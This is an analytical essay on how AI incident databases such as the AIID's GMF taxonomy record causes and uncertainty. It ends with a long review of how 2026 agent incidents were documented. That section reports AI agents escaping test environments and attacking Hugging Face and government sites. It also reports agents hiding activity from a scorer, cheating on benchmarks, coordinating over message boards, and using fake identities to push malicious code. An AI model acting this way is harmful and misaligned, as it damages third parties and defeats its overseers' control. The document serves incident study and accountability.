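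*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy for analyzing the causes of failures, designed for the AI Incident Database (AIID).

### Goals, methods and failures

An annotator, the person who labels an incident, first records what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. The annotator then records how its developers built it, for example with a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models), and finally the technical causes of the failure, such as "concept drift", where the world has changed since the model was trained. News reports nearly always reveal what the system was for, sometimes reveal how it was built, and seldom reveal why it failed.

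Every label is either "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known label as one that almost certainly applies and a potential label as one that probably does. A merely conceivable cause should therefore get no label, though a reader who hasn't seen the definition could easily think "potential" covers it.

The annotator supports each label with a passage from a news report, called a snippet, and can add a comment explaining the choice. The comment matters most when the annotator has inferred a cause that no journalist suggested. Annotators can also create new labels for failures that don't fit the existing ones.

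The workflow has six steps:

1. Label the system's goal from the news reports.
2. Find earlier incidents in the database with the same goal.
3. Gather what technical experts know about systems of this kind.
4. Label the likely methods, using the reports, the earlier incidents and the experts' knowledge.
5. Search the earlier incidents again, this time by method.
6. Label the likely causes of the failure in the same way.

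Looking up earlier incidents gives annotators a rough idea of base rates, which Heuer's method for intelligence analysts leaves out. But many of the earlier labels are guesses too. If an annotator decides that one translation system probably used a transformer, the next annotator may find that label and repeat it. After ten incidents, the database can then appear to contain ten separate findings, even though they all depend on the first guess. The comments are the main protection against this, if people read them before copying the label.

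### From a mistranslated greeting to labels

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the workflow with incident 72. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police suspected that he was planning an attack with the bulldozer and arrested him. They released him some hours later, when they realised the mistake. Facebook apologised and said it was investigating.

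Journalists offered more than one explanation for the mistranslation. One article in the AI Incident Database states as fact that the system confused the caption with a similar Arabic word meaning "to hurt". Another points to the many dialects that make Arabic hard for machines to translate. *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the published description of the mistake "puzzling".

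Pittaras and McGregor take the goal, "Translation", directly from the reports. The other rows below are examples of how their rules could apply to this evidence, not the database's own labels for the incident.

| Set | Candidate label | Support | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Translation | The reports describe an automatic translation service | Known |
| Method | Transformer | Only general knowledge of translation systems | Potential at most |
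| Failure | Limited dataset | An article mentions the difficulty of Arabic dialects | Potential at most |
| Failure | Confusion with a similar word | An article states it as fact | No label, because it describes the error and not what led the system to make it |

The method shows how earlier incidents can mislead an annotator. Researchers first published the transformer design in June 2017, four months before the arrest. An annotator who relied on a list of more recent translation failures might well label Facebook's system a transformer, although Facebook may still have been using an older design.

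According to the same news reports, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. If one had, the police would probably not have arrested the man. GMF has no label for this cause because it covers only technical failures, so the incident would appear in a count of translation errors but not in any count of police errors. Pittaras and McGregor said they planned to add other perspectives, including human factors.

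Snippets also let readers catch an editor's mistakes. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page gives "hurt them" as the Hebrew translation, while the article gives it as the English one. The difference doesn't matter much here, but an annotator who wanted to know which language pair was mistranslated would need the original passage.

### The first 41 incidents

Pittaras and McGregor reported results for 41 incidents, or 12.4 per cent of the database at the time. The annotators, who were PhD-level researchers and engineers, gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. Of all the labels, 48.68 per cent were known and 51.32 per cent were potential.

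The averages imply about 304 labels in total, of which 148 were known. Pittaras and McGregor do not report the split for each set, but they say that goals are nearly always known. If all of the roughly 49 goals were known, only 99 (39 per cent) of the other 255 labels were. Those labels describe how a system worked and why it failed, so the experts marked doubt about most of them. The known share may be lower still for causes alone.

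A field that held only one cause would have excluded nearly three-quarters of the causes these annotators entered. But some of the extra causes may be alternatives that the annotator could not choose between. GMF does not show whether two potential causes probably acted together or are alternative explanations.

### Dates and boundaries

Before anyone considers the cause, an editor has to decide when an incident happened and where it ends. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and identifies the patterns that gave editors the most trouble.

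In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities began using the parts of the algorithm that caused the problem. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family.

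Atherton and McGregor say editors should date an incident by the harmful event if they can, then by when harm first occurred, then by the earliest identifiable event in a series. If all of these are unknown, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report, and finally the date of the article they are working from. This order is sensible for a single entry, but a chart of incidents by year will mix all six kinds of date, so an apparent rise could partly reflect the timing of lawsuits.

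Articles about the same event belong to one entry, as do later lawsuits and regulators' findings about it. Incident 72, for example, has 26 articles. Similar events are harder to separate. Many crashes involve the same car model and driving software, and Paeth and colleagues note that the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

The AI Incident Database classifies a repeated failure as a "variant" if it is a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors therefore need some idea of the cause before they can decide how to file the event. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs substantially, Atherton and McGregor recommend the looser label "related incident". They also allow separate entries for a disinformation campaign and one notable video within it, which makes both easier to find, but anyone adding up entries will count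 the video twice.

Some harms have no clear individual victim. One entry concerns a report that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues count such cases as incidents but say they may be the hardest to analyse and compare.

### Facts that editors cannot get

Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that are unavailable and facts that are unattainable. The exact version of a model is unavailable if the company knows it but keeps it private. A deleted log is unattainable. Paeth and colleagues say the same of certainty about whether the harm would have happened without the AI, because nobody can observe the alternative. Mandatory reporting would help with unavailable facts but would not eliminate unattainable ones. The distinction resembles the one between "conditional" and "unassessable" in drug safety,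 but the AIID does not mark the two separately.

In 2024 Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the database's core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty and left it to added schemes such as GMF. Atherton and McGregor's guide of October 2026 goes somewhat further by allowing editors to add a brief note if the AI's involvement is disputed or they had to choose between possible dates. But editors are supposed to use these notes sparingly, and free text is hard to count or search.

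Atherton and McGregor also discourage the tag "Unknown". The AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page, for example, groups a Russian disinformation campaign with an Iranian hacking operation, as if both had used the same system. In their guide, they prefer an informative tag, such as "generative AI developers", or no tag if even that is uncertain. This keeps the counts cleaner, but omitting the tag leaves no record that an editor looked into the question.

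Editors must not infer the developer from a tool's visual style or popularity. The GMF workflow allows a similar inference about a system's method, based on other systems with the same goal. These practices are compatible because a wrong guess about a method, marked "potential", does less damage than naming the wrong company.

### "Reportedly" and "allegedly" in titles

Most people who look up an incident will see its title first. Titles have no "known" or "potential" labels, so editors express doubt with adverbs. Atherton and McGregor recommend "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" for claims that rest on a source or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits what happened but disputes the cause, the editor should state the event plainly and hedge only the cause. A court's finding needs no hedge, but after a settlement without an admission, the editor should still describe the wrongdoing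 as alleged.

Some titles listed in September 2026 on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page express doubt with a single adverb, and what it applies to varies. In "ChatGPT Was Reportedly Used to Plan" a knife attack in Zurich, the doubt is about the AI's role, a claim that comes from an indictment, and not about the attack. In a title about a Florida man who "allegedly" used AI to make sexual images of a neighbour, the doubt is about what he did. In a third, an AI medical scribe "reportedly" added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record, and the word could apply to the claim being false, to the AI having added it, or to both.

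Editors do not hedge titles consistently. In one title, a former police officer in California "reportedly" used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman, although the attached report announces his guilty plea. In another, a police lieutenant in Kansas used the same system to monitor his estranged wife, with no hedge, although the report shown covers only his arrest. The California announcement begins by mentioning confidential databases in general, so "reportedly" may refer to the particular system, and the Kansas entry may have stronger evidence elsewhere. But someone who reads only the titles would probably trust the Kansas claim more, even though the attached report supports the California claim better. Counting titles that contain "allegedly" would therefore be a poor way to measure uncertainty.

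### Corrections and responses

News coverage of an incident often continues after its entry is published. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a new report if it adds important facts, but to rewrite the description only if the essential event, the harm or the AI's part in it has changed. Editors can also record later developments in optional dated notes. If new reporting undermines a central claim, for instance because a supposed deepfake turns out to be genuine, the editor should revise the entry to reflect the doubt. Editors may remove an entry from the incident collection if nothing supports the AI's involvement any more.

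The database also collects responses, which are concrete actions that someone took because of the incident, such as removing content, compensating a victim or opening an investigation. A general announcement about AI safety does not count. Editors sometimes assess these responses. In the AI Incident Database, editors assessing Facebook's action against a manipulation campaign praised the company's clear account of what happened and how it contained the campaign, but noted that it gave no details about preventing a recurrence. Briefly listing what is missing helps later readers, and it would be just as useful when recording causes.

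### How the OECD and MIT record causes

The OECD's monitor sorts news events into AI incidents, AI hazards and complementary information. It lists *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) as a hazard because the entry's AI-generated explanation describes only possible future harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* similarly distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Both schemes can record doubt about whether anyone suffered harm, which is separate from doubt about whether AI caused it.

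In June 2025 Facebook wrongly suspended large numbers of groups, and people suspected its automated moderation was the cause. The OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025) first mentions "suspicions", then states that the AI's malfunction "directly led to harm", and then says that Meta "has not fully confirmed the AI system's role". It still classifies the event as an AI incident because the AI's involvement was plausible. Readers of the entry can see the doubt, but a chart of incidents would count the suspensions the same way as a case with a confirmed cause.

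MIT's AI Incident Tracker labels the AIID's incidents and presents them in interactive charts. A language-model pipeline built and run by the company Arcola AI produces the labels. Three of them concern cause: whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. For each, the pipeline can also assign "Other", which covers cases where the source is unclear.

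The AI Incident Database rarely records uncertainty about intent. Its MIT page lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 marked "Other", or 1.2 per cent. Intent can be easier to judge than a technical cause. For example, cloning a relative's voice for a scam is clearly deliberate. Even so, 1.2 per cent looks low next to the 51 per cent of GMF labels that experts marked as only potential. Offering two main choices and a rarely used third probably encourages a definite answer.

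The tracker also records one main cause for each incident. For the AI Incident Database's *Facebook's Automated Tools Failed to Adequately Remove Hate Speech, Violence, and Incitement*, the pipeline chose "AI", though someone else might blame the managers who relied on those tools. The category is defined as the entity the source "presented as" the main cause, which is careful wording for a news article. In a pie chart, however, readers can easily mistake how journalists presented events for what happened. In its summary, MIT writes that about half of incidents "were tagged as" intentionally caused, which preserves the distinction only if people quote the full phrase.

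An explicit "unknown" option can also be ambiguous. An older CSET scheme in the AI Incident Database had one, and the entry for Norman, an experimental system from the MIT Media Lab, gives the nature of the problem as "Unknown/unclear". But the same entry lists violent content from Reddit among the system's data, which seems to explain much of the problem. The coder may have meant that none of the available categories fitted.

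In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that neither the AIID nor AIAAIC, another public collection, had a standard field for causes. They propose adding one for "root causes or contributing factors". For telecoms and power networks, they suggest four categories: misconfiguration, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human-related errors. They include no "unknown" category and no way to mark confidence in the recorded cause.

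### How much anyone has labelled

Labelling by hand is slow. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels and 214 with labels from CSET's scheme for describing harm. Each set covered between 25 and 30 per cent of the database. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the AIID held 1,366 incidents by March 2026 and that most entries had only the core fields. If nobody had added GMF labels since 2024, the share of incidents with them would have fallen to 14 per cent.

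The labelled incidents also seem to involve an older generation of AI. The GMF page lists 37 incidents with autonomous driving as a known goal, 24 with face recognition and 18 with chatbots. The most common known technology is visual object detection, with 74 incidents. Someone who used these counts to decide what to test in a coding agent would be relying mostly on incidents involving cars and cameras.

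It is also unclear how often two annotators would choose the same label. CSET's team revised its definitions, examples and procedures to make annotators more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the differences but did not eliminate them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to a case. They give no figure for agreement. The AIID publishes individual annotators' work separately, for example in *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, so researchers could compare labels for incidents that more than one person annotated.

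Language models can label far more incidents than people can. The MIT page's 988 incidents are more than five times the number that had GMF labels in 2024. MIT does not give an error rate alongside its main findings, so readers can't tell how many of the labels a careful person would change. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A model labelling incidents could similarly accept the claim in a confident headline. To check, two people and the pipeline could label the same random sample of a few hundred incidents, with "unclear" available to all three.

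### Adding up uncertain labels

The live GMF page lists separate counts for known and potential causes, but only for the five most common labels of each kind. The fifth most common potential cause has 15 incidents, so any potential cause not shown has at most 15.

| Technical cause | Known | Potential | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 | 92 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | 15 at most | 47 to 62 |
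| Lack of transparency | 42 | 15 at most | 42 to 57 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 | 64 |

Distributional bias (a skew in the data) ranks fourth among the known causes. If someone dropped the modifiers "known" and "potential" and added the columns, it would rank second, however many potential labels the two causes just above it have, assuming no incident has the same label twice. A report could then call distributional bias the second most common cause of AI failure, even though 39 per cent of its cases are no more than probable.

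Counting only the known labels favours causes that outsiders can see. Journalists can usually establish that a system exposed private data, but they can rarely inspect its training data. "Limited dataset" is the most common potential cause, with 26 incidents, but is not among the five most common known causes. A regulator who ignored potential labels could conclude that problems with training data hardly mattered.

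A compromise is to weight each label by the chance that it is right. If "almost certainly" means 95 per cent and "probably" means 70 per cent, the expected number of incidents with distributional bias is 0.95 × 39 + 0.70 × 25, or about 55. For unsafe exposure or access, it is between 45 and 55, depending on the number of potential labels. These weights are made up, but they show that the two causes could be almost tied, which is a fairer reading than either ranking.

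The weighted total can still look more precise than it is. If the 25 potential labels are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the expected number of correct labels is 17.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. But if annotators based all 25 on one assumption about how such systems work, there is a 70 per cent chance that all are right and a 30 per cent chance that none are. The expected number is the same, but the standard deviation is about 11.5. The GMF workflow encourages annotators to consult earlier labels, so the actual standard deviation is probably between these two figures.

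*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most came from use-related issues. This is plausible, because many involve deepfakes and scams. But news articles describe what users did far more often than what happened during training, so the gap between use-related and other causes may partly reflect what journalists can see. When a study reports a single percentage for each cause, readers need to know how many incidents had no clear cause and how the researchers classified them to interpret the figures.

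Keeping uncertain labels has few drawbacks by comparison. A chart can show known and potential causes as two parts of the same bar, and anyone who needs a single number can state the weights they chose. Some incidents eventually get a court ruling, a regulator's report or a technical postmortem. AIID editors could use these to check how many of the earlier "potential" labels were right, and replace the made-up weights with measured ones. If only 40 per cent were right, it would be inaccurate to describe such labels as "probably" correct.

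## How the agent incidents of 2026 were recorded

Database editors can only label what other people have written down. For the agent incidents of 2026, most of the written records came from AI developers, a testing company, a government institute, a few nonprofits and some volunteers. These records look very different, but a reader can ask of each one what its writers observed, what they inferred, what they left open, and what changed later.

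### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to an opinion article in ThePrint, Hugging Face noticed a surge of activity on its systems in mid-July, with more than 17,000 actions and queries by the attackers. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it recorded the model and its operator as unknown. It had little basis for identifying either from its own server logs, since OpenAI had the transcripts.

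On 21 July, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). This filled the gap in Hugging Face's record without contradicting it. If Hugging Face had blamed a criminal gang in its first notice, it would have had to retract that five days later.

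Neither announcement established why the agents had done it, so commentators offered their own explanations. The article in ThePrint remarks that the agents did a poor job of hiding, which assumes they were trying to hide from Hugging Face. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read, the agents that wanted to conceal something were worried about an automated scorer at OpenAI, so they may have seen no reason to hide what they did on servers outside OpenAI.

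### What six days on site changed

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and Redwood Research, originally had two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. They wrote a report that raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and they returned on 15 and 16 August.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most agents selected this way had taken part, so the transcripts could show how the attack unfolded but not how many agents had stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators needed a sample like this to find that nearly all the agents active on the board joined the attack.

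The investigators also misread the term PHASEONE at first. It kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning, and they took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. According to a footnote by Wijk and colleagues, the investigators learned on their last visit that it was a name and usually referred to a single agent. While that agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators had been right from the start that the term kept appearing, but if they had published after their second visit, they might well have overlooked one of the attack's main organisers.

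Wijk and colleagues use no formal confidence labels in their report, but their wording often serves the same purpose. They write "OpenAI stated" for claims they took from the company, for instance that it had not intended the main model for production, and "our evidence indicates" for their own conclusions, such as which models the agents were running on. They also list things they don't know, including why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

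The summary, at least, is cautious about motive. It describes the attack as one that "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer rather than to steal the answers. "Seemed" marks this as an inference, and "primarily" leaves room for other motives. Most of the evidence for this motive comes from what the agents wrote. Their actions provide some support, because activity against Hugging Face fell after it had failed to produce anything useful about the scorer. But many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, which would have reduced the activity whatever the motive was.

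The report omits this hedge elsewhere. One heading states that the agents attacked Hugging Face "for clues", and a later passage states that they joined because they believed it would help the others. Someone who skims the headings will draw a firmer conclusion than the summary supports. Much further down, the report includes one sentence on a rival explanation. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they acted on requests from the board. The investigators could not follow this up because it was out of scope.

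### Who decides what investigators may ask

METR had already published a proposal in July for what outsiders should investigate after an incident like this. Six of its topics match questions that Wijk and colleagues went on to answer: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. The proposal also had three topics that the agreement with OpenAI left out:

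- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards from training and the agents' continued access to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

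OpenAI asked the investigators to also consider whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour, and they found that it had. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but investigators who are allowed to examine the benchmark and not the training will have more to report about the benchmark, and readers could easily conclude that a badly made test was to blame.

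In its own technical report, published around the same time, OpenAI admitted the other explanation, accidental training in cheating, which is more damaging to the company than a faulty benchmark. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and their terms excluded checking OpenAI's claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word on the cause, which is what matters most for preventing a recurrence.

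The Center for AI Safety's newsletter introduced the two documents as "two postmortems". They are not independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' findings and the outsiders relied on OpenAI's data. Any agreement between them about what the agents did is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if each team had collected its own evidence.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's limits. It was still investigating the attack, and the narrow scope allowed the outside investigators to publish within a month. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and added data when they pointed out gaps. It also let them publish the scope, so readers can see what the investigators were not allowed to examine. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent.

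The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit that this affected editing and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. An investigator who relies on companies' invitations can report honestly within the agreed scope and still be badly placed to demand a wider one. A regulator or an independent agency wouldn't have this problem.

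### One misconfiguration, several explanations

Anthropic had more control over its first account of the attacks by its own models because none of the victims it could reach had noticed them. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. A fourth incident, a January attack that the first search had missed, was added in September.

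The published explanations differ in emphasis. Willison (2026) and Help Net Security both quote Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, but they chose passages that describe the cause in different words. Irregular later published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

| Account | Stated cause | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as quoted by Willison | A "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and its partner about internet access | Agree on the test conditions in writing |
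| Anthropic, as quoted by Help Net Security | A "misconfiguration" that left machines connected to the internet | Test the connection before each run |
| Irregular | "Human oversight", which gave a fictional company the name of a real domain, together with internet access | Check invented names against real domains, and control the connection |

These explanations are compatible, and an organisation could make all the repairs. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, Anthropic accepts that "many factors contributed" and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to begin repairs without first dividing the blame.

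The accounts also differ on the number of incidents. Irregular says that its customers' later disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". The title of Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests instead that yet another company's AI had gone wrong. A database that counted underlying faults might have a single entry, while Anthropic's way of counting produces four for Claude alone.

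Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company when it was looking for a fictional one because the two had the same name. A shared name doesn't explain the case of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The internet connection is the only fault common to all of Anthropic's incidents.

Irregular goes further and says it does not believe the incident with the shared name reveals anything particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. It reasons that the real site lacked several common security practices, so most frontier models could easily have exploited it. This is a fair point about capability, but it doesn't address behaviour because it doesn't explain why a model tried to break in.

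"Misconfiguration" also doesn't explain why so few runs went wrong. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Even if only a tenth of those runs were actually connected, more than 99.9 per cent of the connected runs would have ended without a break-in. The attacks required a connection, but an investigator still has to find out what was different about the six runs.

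The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", and that the environment had accidentally given the model false information, which it believed. That may be right for some of the incidents, but it is a poor description of Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after working out that its target was probably real. Anthropic said this was the only case of its kind.

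The January attack fits The Next Web's description better. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to exit eight times and could not, then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation and attacked it. The model considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

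Anthropic later questioned the model about the attack. In 79 per cent of its answers, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and in the other 21 per cent as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. It never said that the owner was probably an unrelated third party. Asking many times was good practice, and in every answer the model treated the machine as a legitimate target. But it never mentioned the doubt it had briefly written down during the attack, so the transcript is the better source for what it had considered.

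SC Media reports that Anthropic also blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Unlike "misconfiguration", these terms concern the models' behaviour, but they are still hypotheses and need different evidence. "Recklessness" normally means going ahead despite recognising a risk. The transcripts support this description much better for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6, which hardly ever wrote about the risk.

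Anthropic announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR could look for the kind of broader pattern that OpenAI's terms had excluded.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, but the report is still a relevant example of how to report redactions. METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The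 report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. For the Hugging Face report, the investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text. Readers can therefore check the reasoning about Hugging Face much more thoroughly than the reasoning about Anthropic's research.

METR has taken similar care in reporting on its own evaluations. On 31 August METR (2026) wrote that it had done "an initial scan" of them and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that a more detailed update would follow. Both qualifications are necessary, since Anthropic's first scan had missed one attack in four.

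### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute found its own case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. In the most serious case, an agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

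UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, the institute found 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute declared one security incident and noted that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Quoting only the figure of 19 would make the event sound more widespread than it was.

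The institute also reports how many runs each of the two models had, so readers can work out rates. Mythos 5 crossed the limits in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models had 44 runs between them and never crossed the limits. That is about nine runs each, and nine runs without a violation rule out only rates above about 28 per cent, so the record is not good evidence that those models behave better. The runs were also not independent. One agent left messages and material in public that later agents found and used, so some of the later actions might not have happened without the earlier ones.

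The institute states the cause firmly: "Fundamentally, the agent took these actions to complete the task". It then lists contributing factors, including the difficulty of the task, the open internet connection, the lack of monitoring designed for the test and the lack of any instruction not to deceive people. Another listed factor, the agent's persistence in pursuing its goal, mostly redescribes the behaviour that needs explaining.

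The institute handled its own misconfiguration better. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The institute compared these runs with others and reported that the fault "does not fully explain" the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. Attributing the Irregular cases to misconfiguration requires the same kind of evidence.

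The report was less consistent about deception. It describes "goal-directed deception" as a by-product of pursuing the task, but elsewhere calls the behaviour "potentially deceptive" and acknowledges that the institute can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent was deceiving a person if it knew that the maintainer was real, but if it took him for a character in the exercise, it was playing a deceptive role in what it believed was a game. The institute could have recorded the false identities as an observation, which holds under either explanation, and left the agent's intention open.

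The statements about harm are more careful. The institute's investigations "have not evidenced" any real-world harm, and the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes adds "to the best of our knowledge". The institute also says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A summary that read "no harm resulted" would leave out the limits of the investigations and the fact that these cases were near misses.

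By August, retellings of the incidents had already added details. Willison's introduction to the paper said that the institute had accidentally attacked "other companies", although the targets the paper describes are people and organisations, such as the maintainers of the open-source project. Risky Bulletin's summary says that some of Mythos 5's internal guardrails "activated" and pulled the model back from attacking a software registry. The guardrails' role is an explanation for the observed fact that the model held back.

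The institute said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and was still working out the scope.

### Naming an operator from outside

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all knew whose agents they were investigating, but outside researchers usually have to infer this from traces on public websites. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by a group of outside researchers in early September, describes some 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on an obscure German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as coming from OpenAI.

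The group labels its reconstruction a "best guess". It had the agents' posts but not their chain of thought, which it expected to reveal much more about motive. It was unsure whether the agents' task was part of training or testing. It believed, but did not claim to know, that these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The page's title, however, names OpenAI without any hedge.

The group also had evidence that did not depend on what the agents said. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers connected this with visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses, apparently by people. OpenAI at first neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own, but later publicly confirmed that they were. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that further searches had found activity both before and after the dates in the original report,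 so the period needed revising. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers also kept finding more sites.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, describes three attempted hacks found in the public records of a web security service. The researchers linked two of them to the wiki agents, giving the matching targets, tactics and timing as their reasons. They did not link the third, against the University of New Mexico, to those agents. Their timeline marks each event as "higher confidence" or "moderate confidence". The evidence is weaker for the earlier, simpler activity from November 2025.

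The agents' methods seemed to become more aggressive between November and June. Cable and colleagues write that this is "consistent with, but does not prove" the idea that the agents learned the behavior over one or more training runs. Different models or harder tasks could also have produced a gradual change.

One of the three targets was an Australian government health institute. On the day Transluce published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. This supports the attribution but may not fully confirm it. Cable and colleagues described the cases only as "likely overlapping". Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) describes access to non-public files at a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, but the attempts Transluce found were against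 a different service on 20 and 21 June.

Transluce had found no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded, but it warned that public records were incomplete, so it could not rule out success by other routes. That warning mattered in the Medicare case, where an agent had gained access.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. Over 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those matched the terms of one question in a public benchmark about finding information online. The match is good evidence of what the agents were doing. The tag is weaker evidence of who ran them, because anyone could have added it. The researchers left a short series of odd queries unexplained because they had no access to the agents' reasoning.

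Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to Library and Archives Canada to OpenAI. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents interacted in unexpected ways with several US government sites, including the Census Bureau's, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*, but this does not establish who was responsible in the Canadian case. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the attribution, but wrongly says that the agents were in search of "private information". Transluce had described attempts to reach public data.

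Volunteers add shorter entries to Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page. Two from October, about searches of old newspapers and an analysis of a jazz recording, include the words "Model and operator unknown". A third names the models because the activity came from public benchmark runs. These models tried to get past a US agency's checks, and the entry records the result as "no successful bypass established". Writing "the attempts failed" would have ruled out a success that left no trace. The newspaper entry also has "potential" in its title, so someone who reads only the list can see that the finding is tentative.

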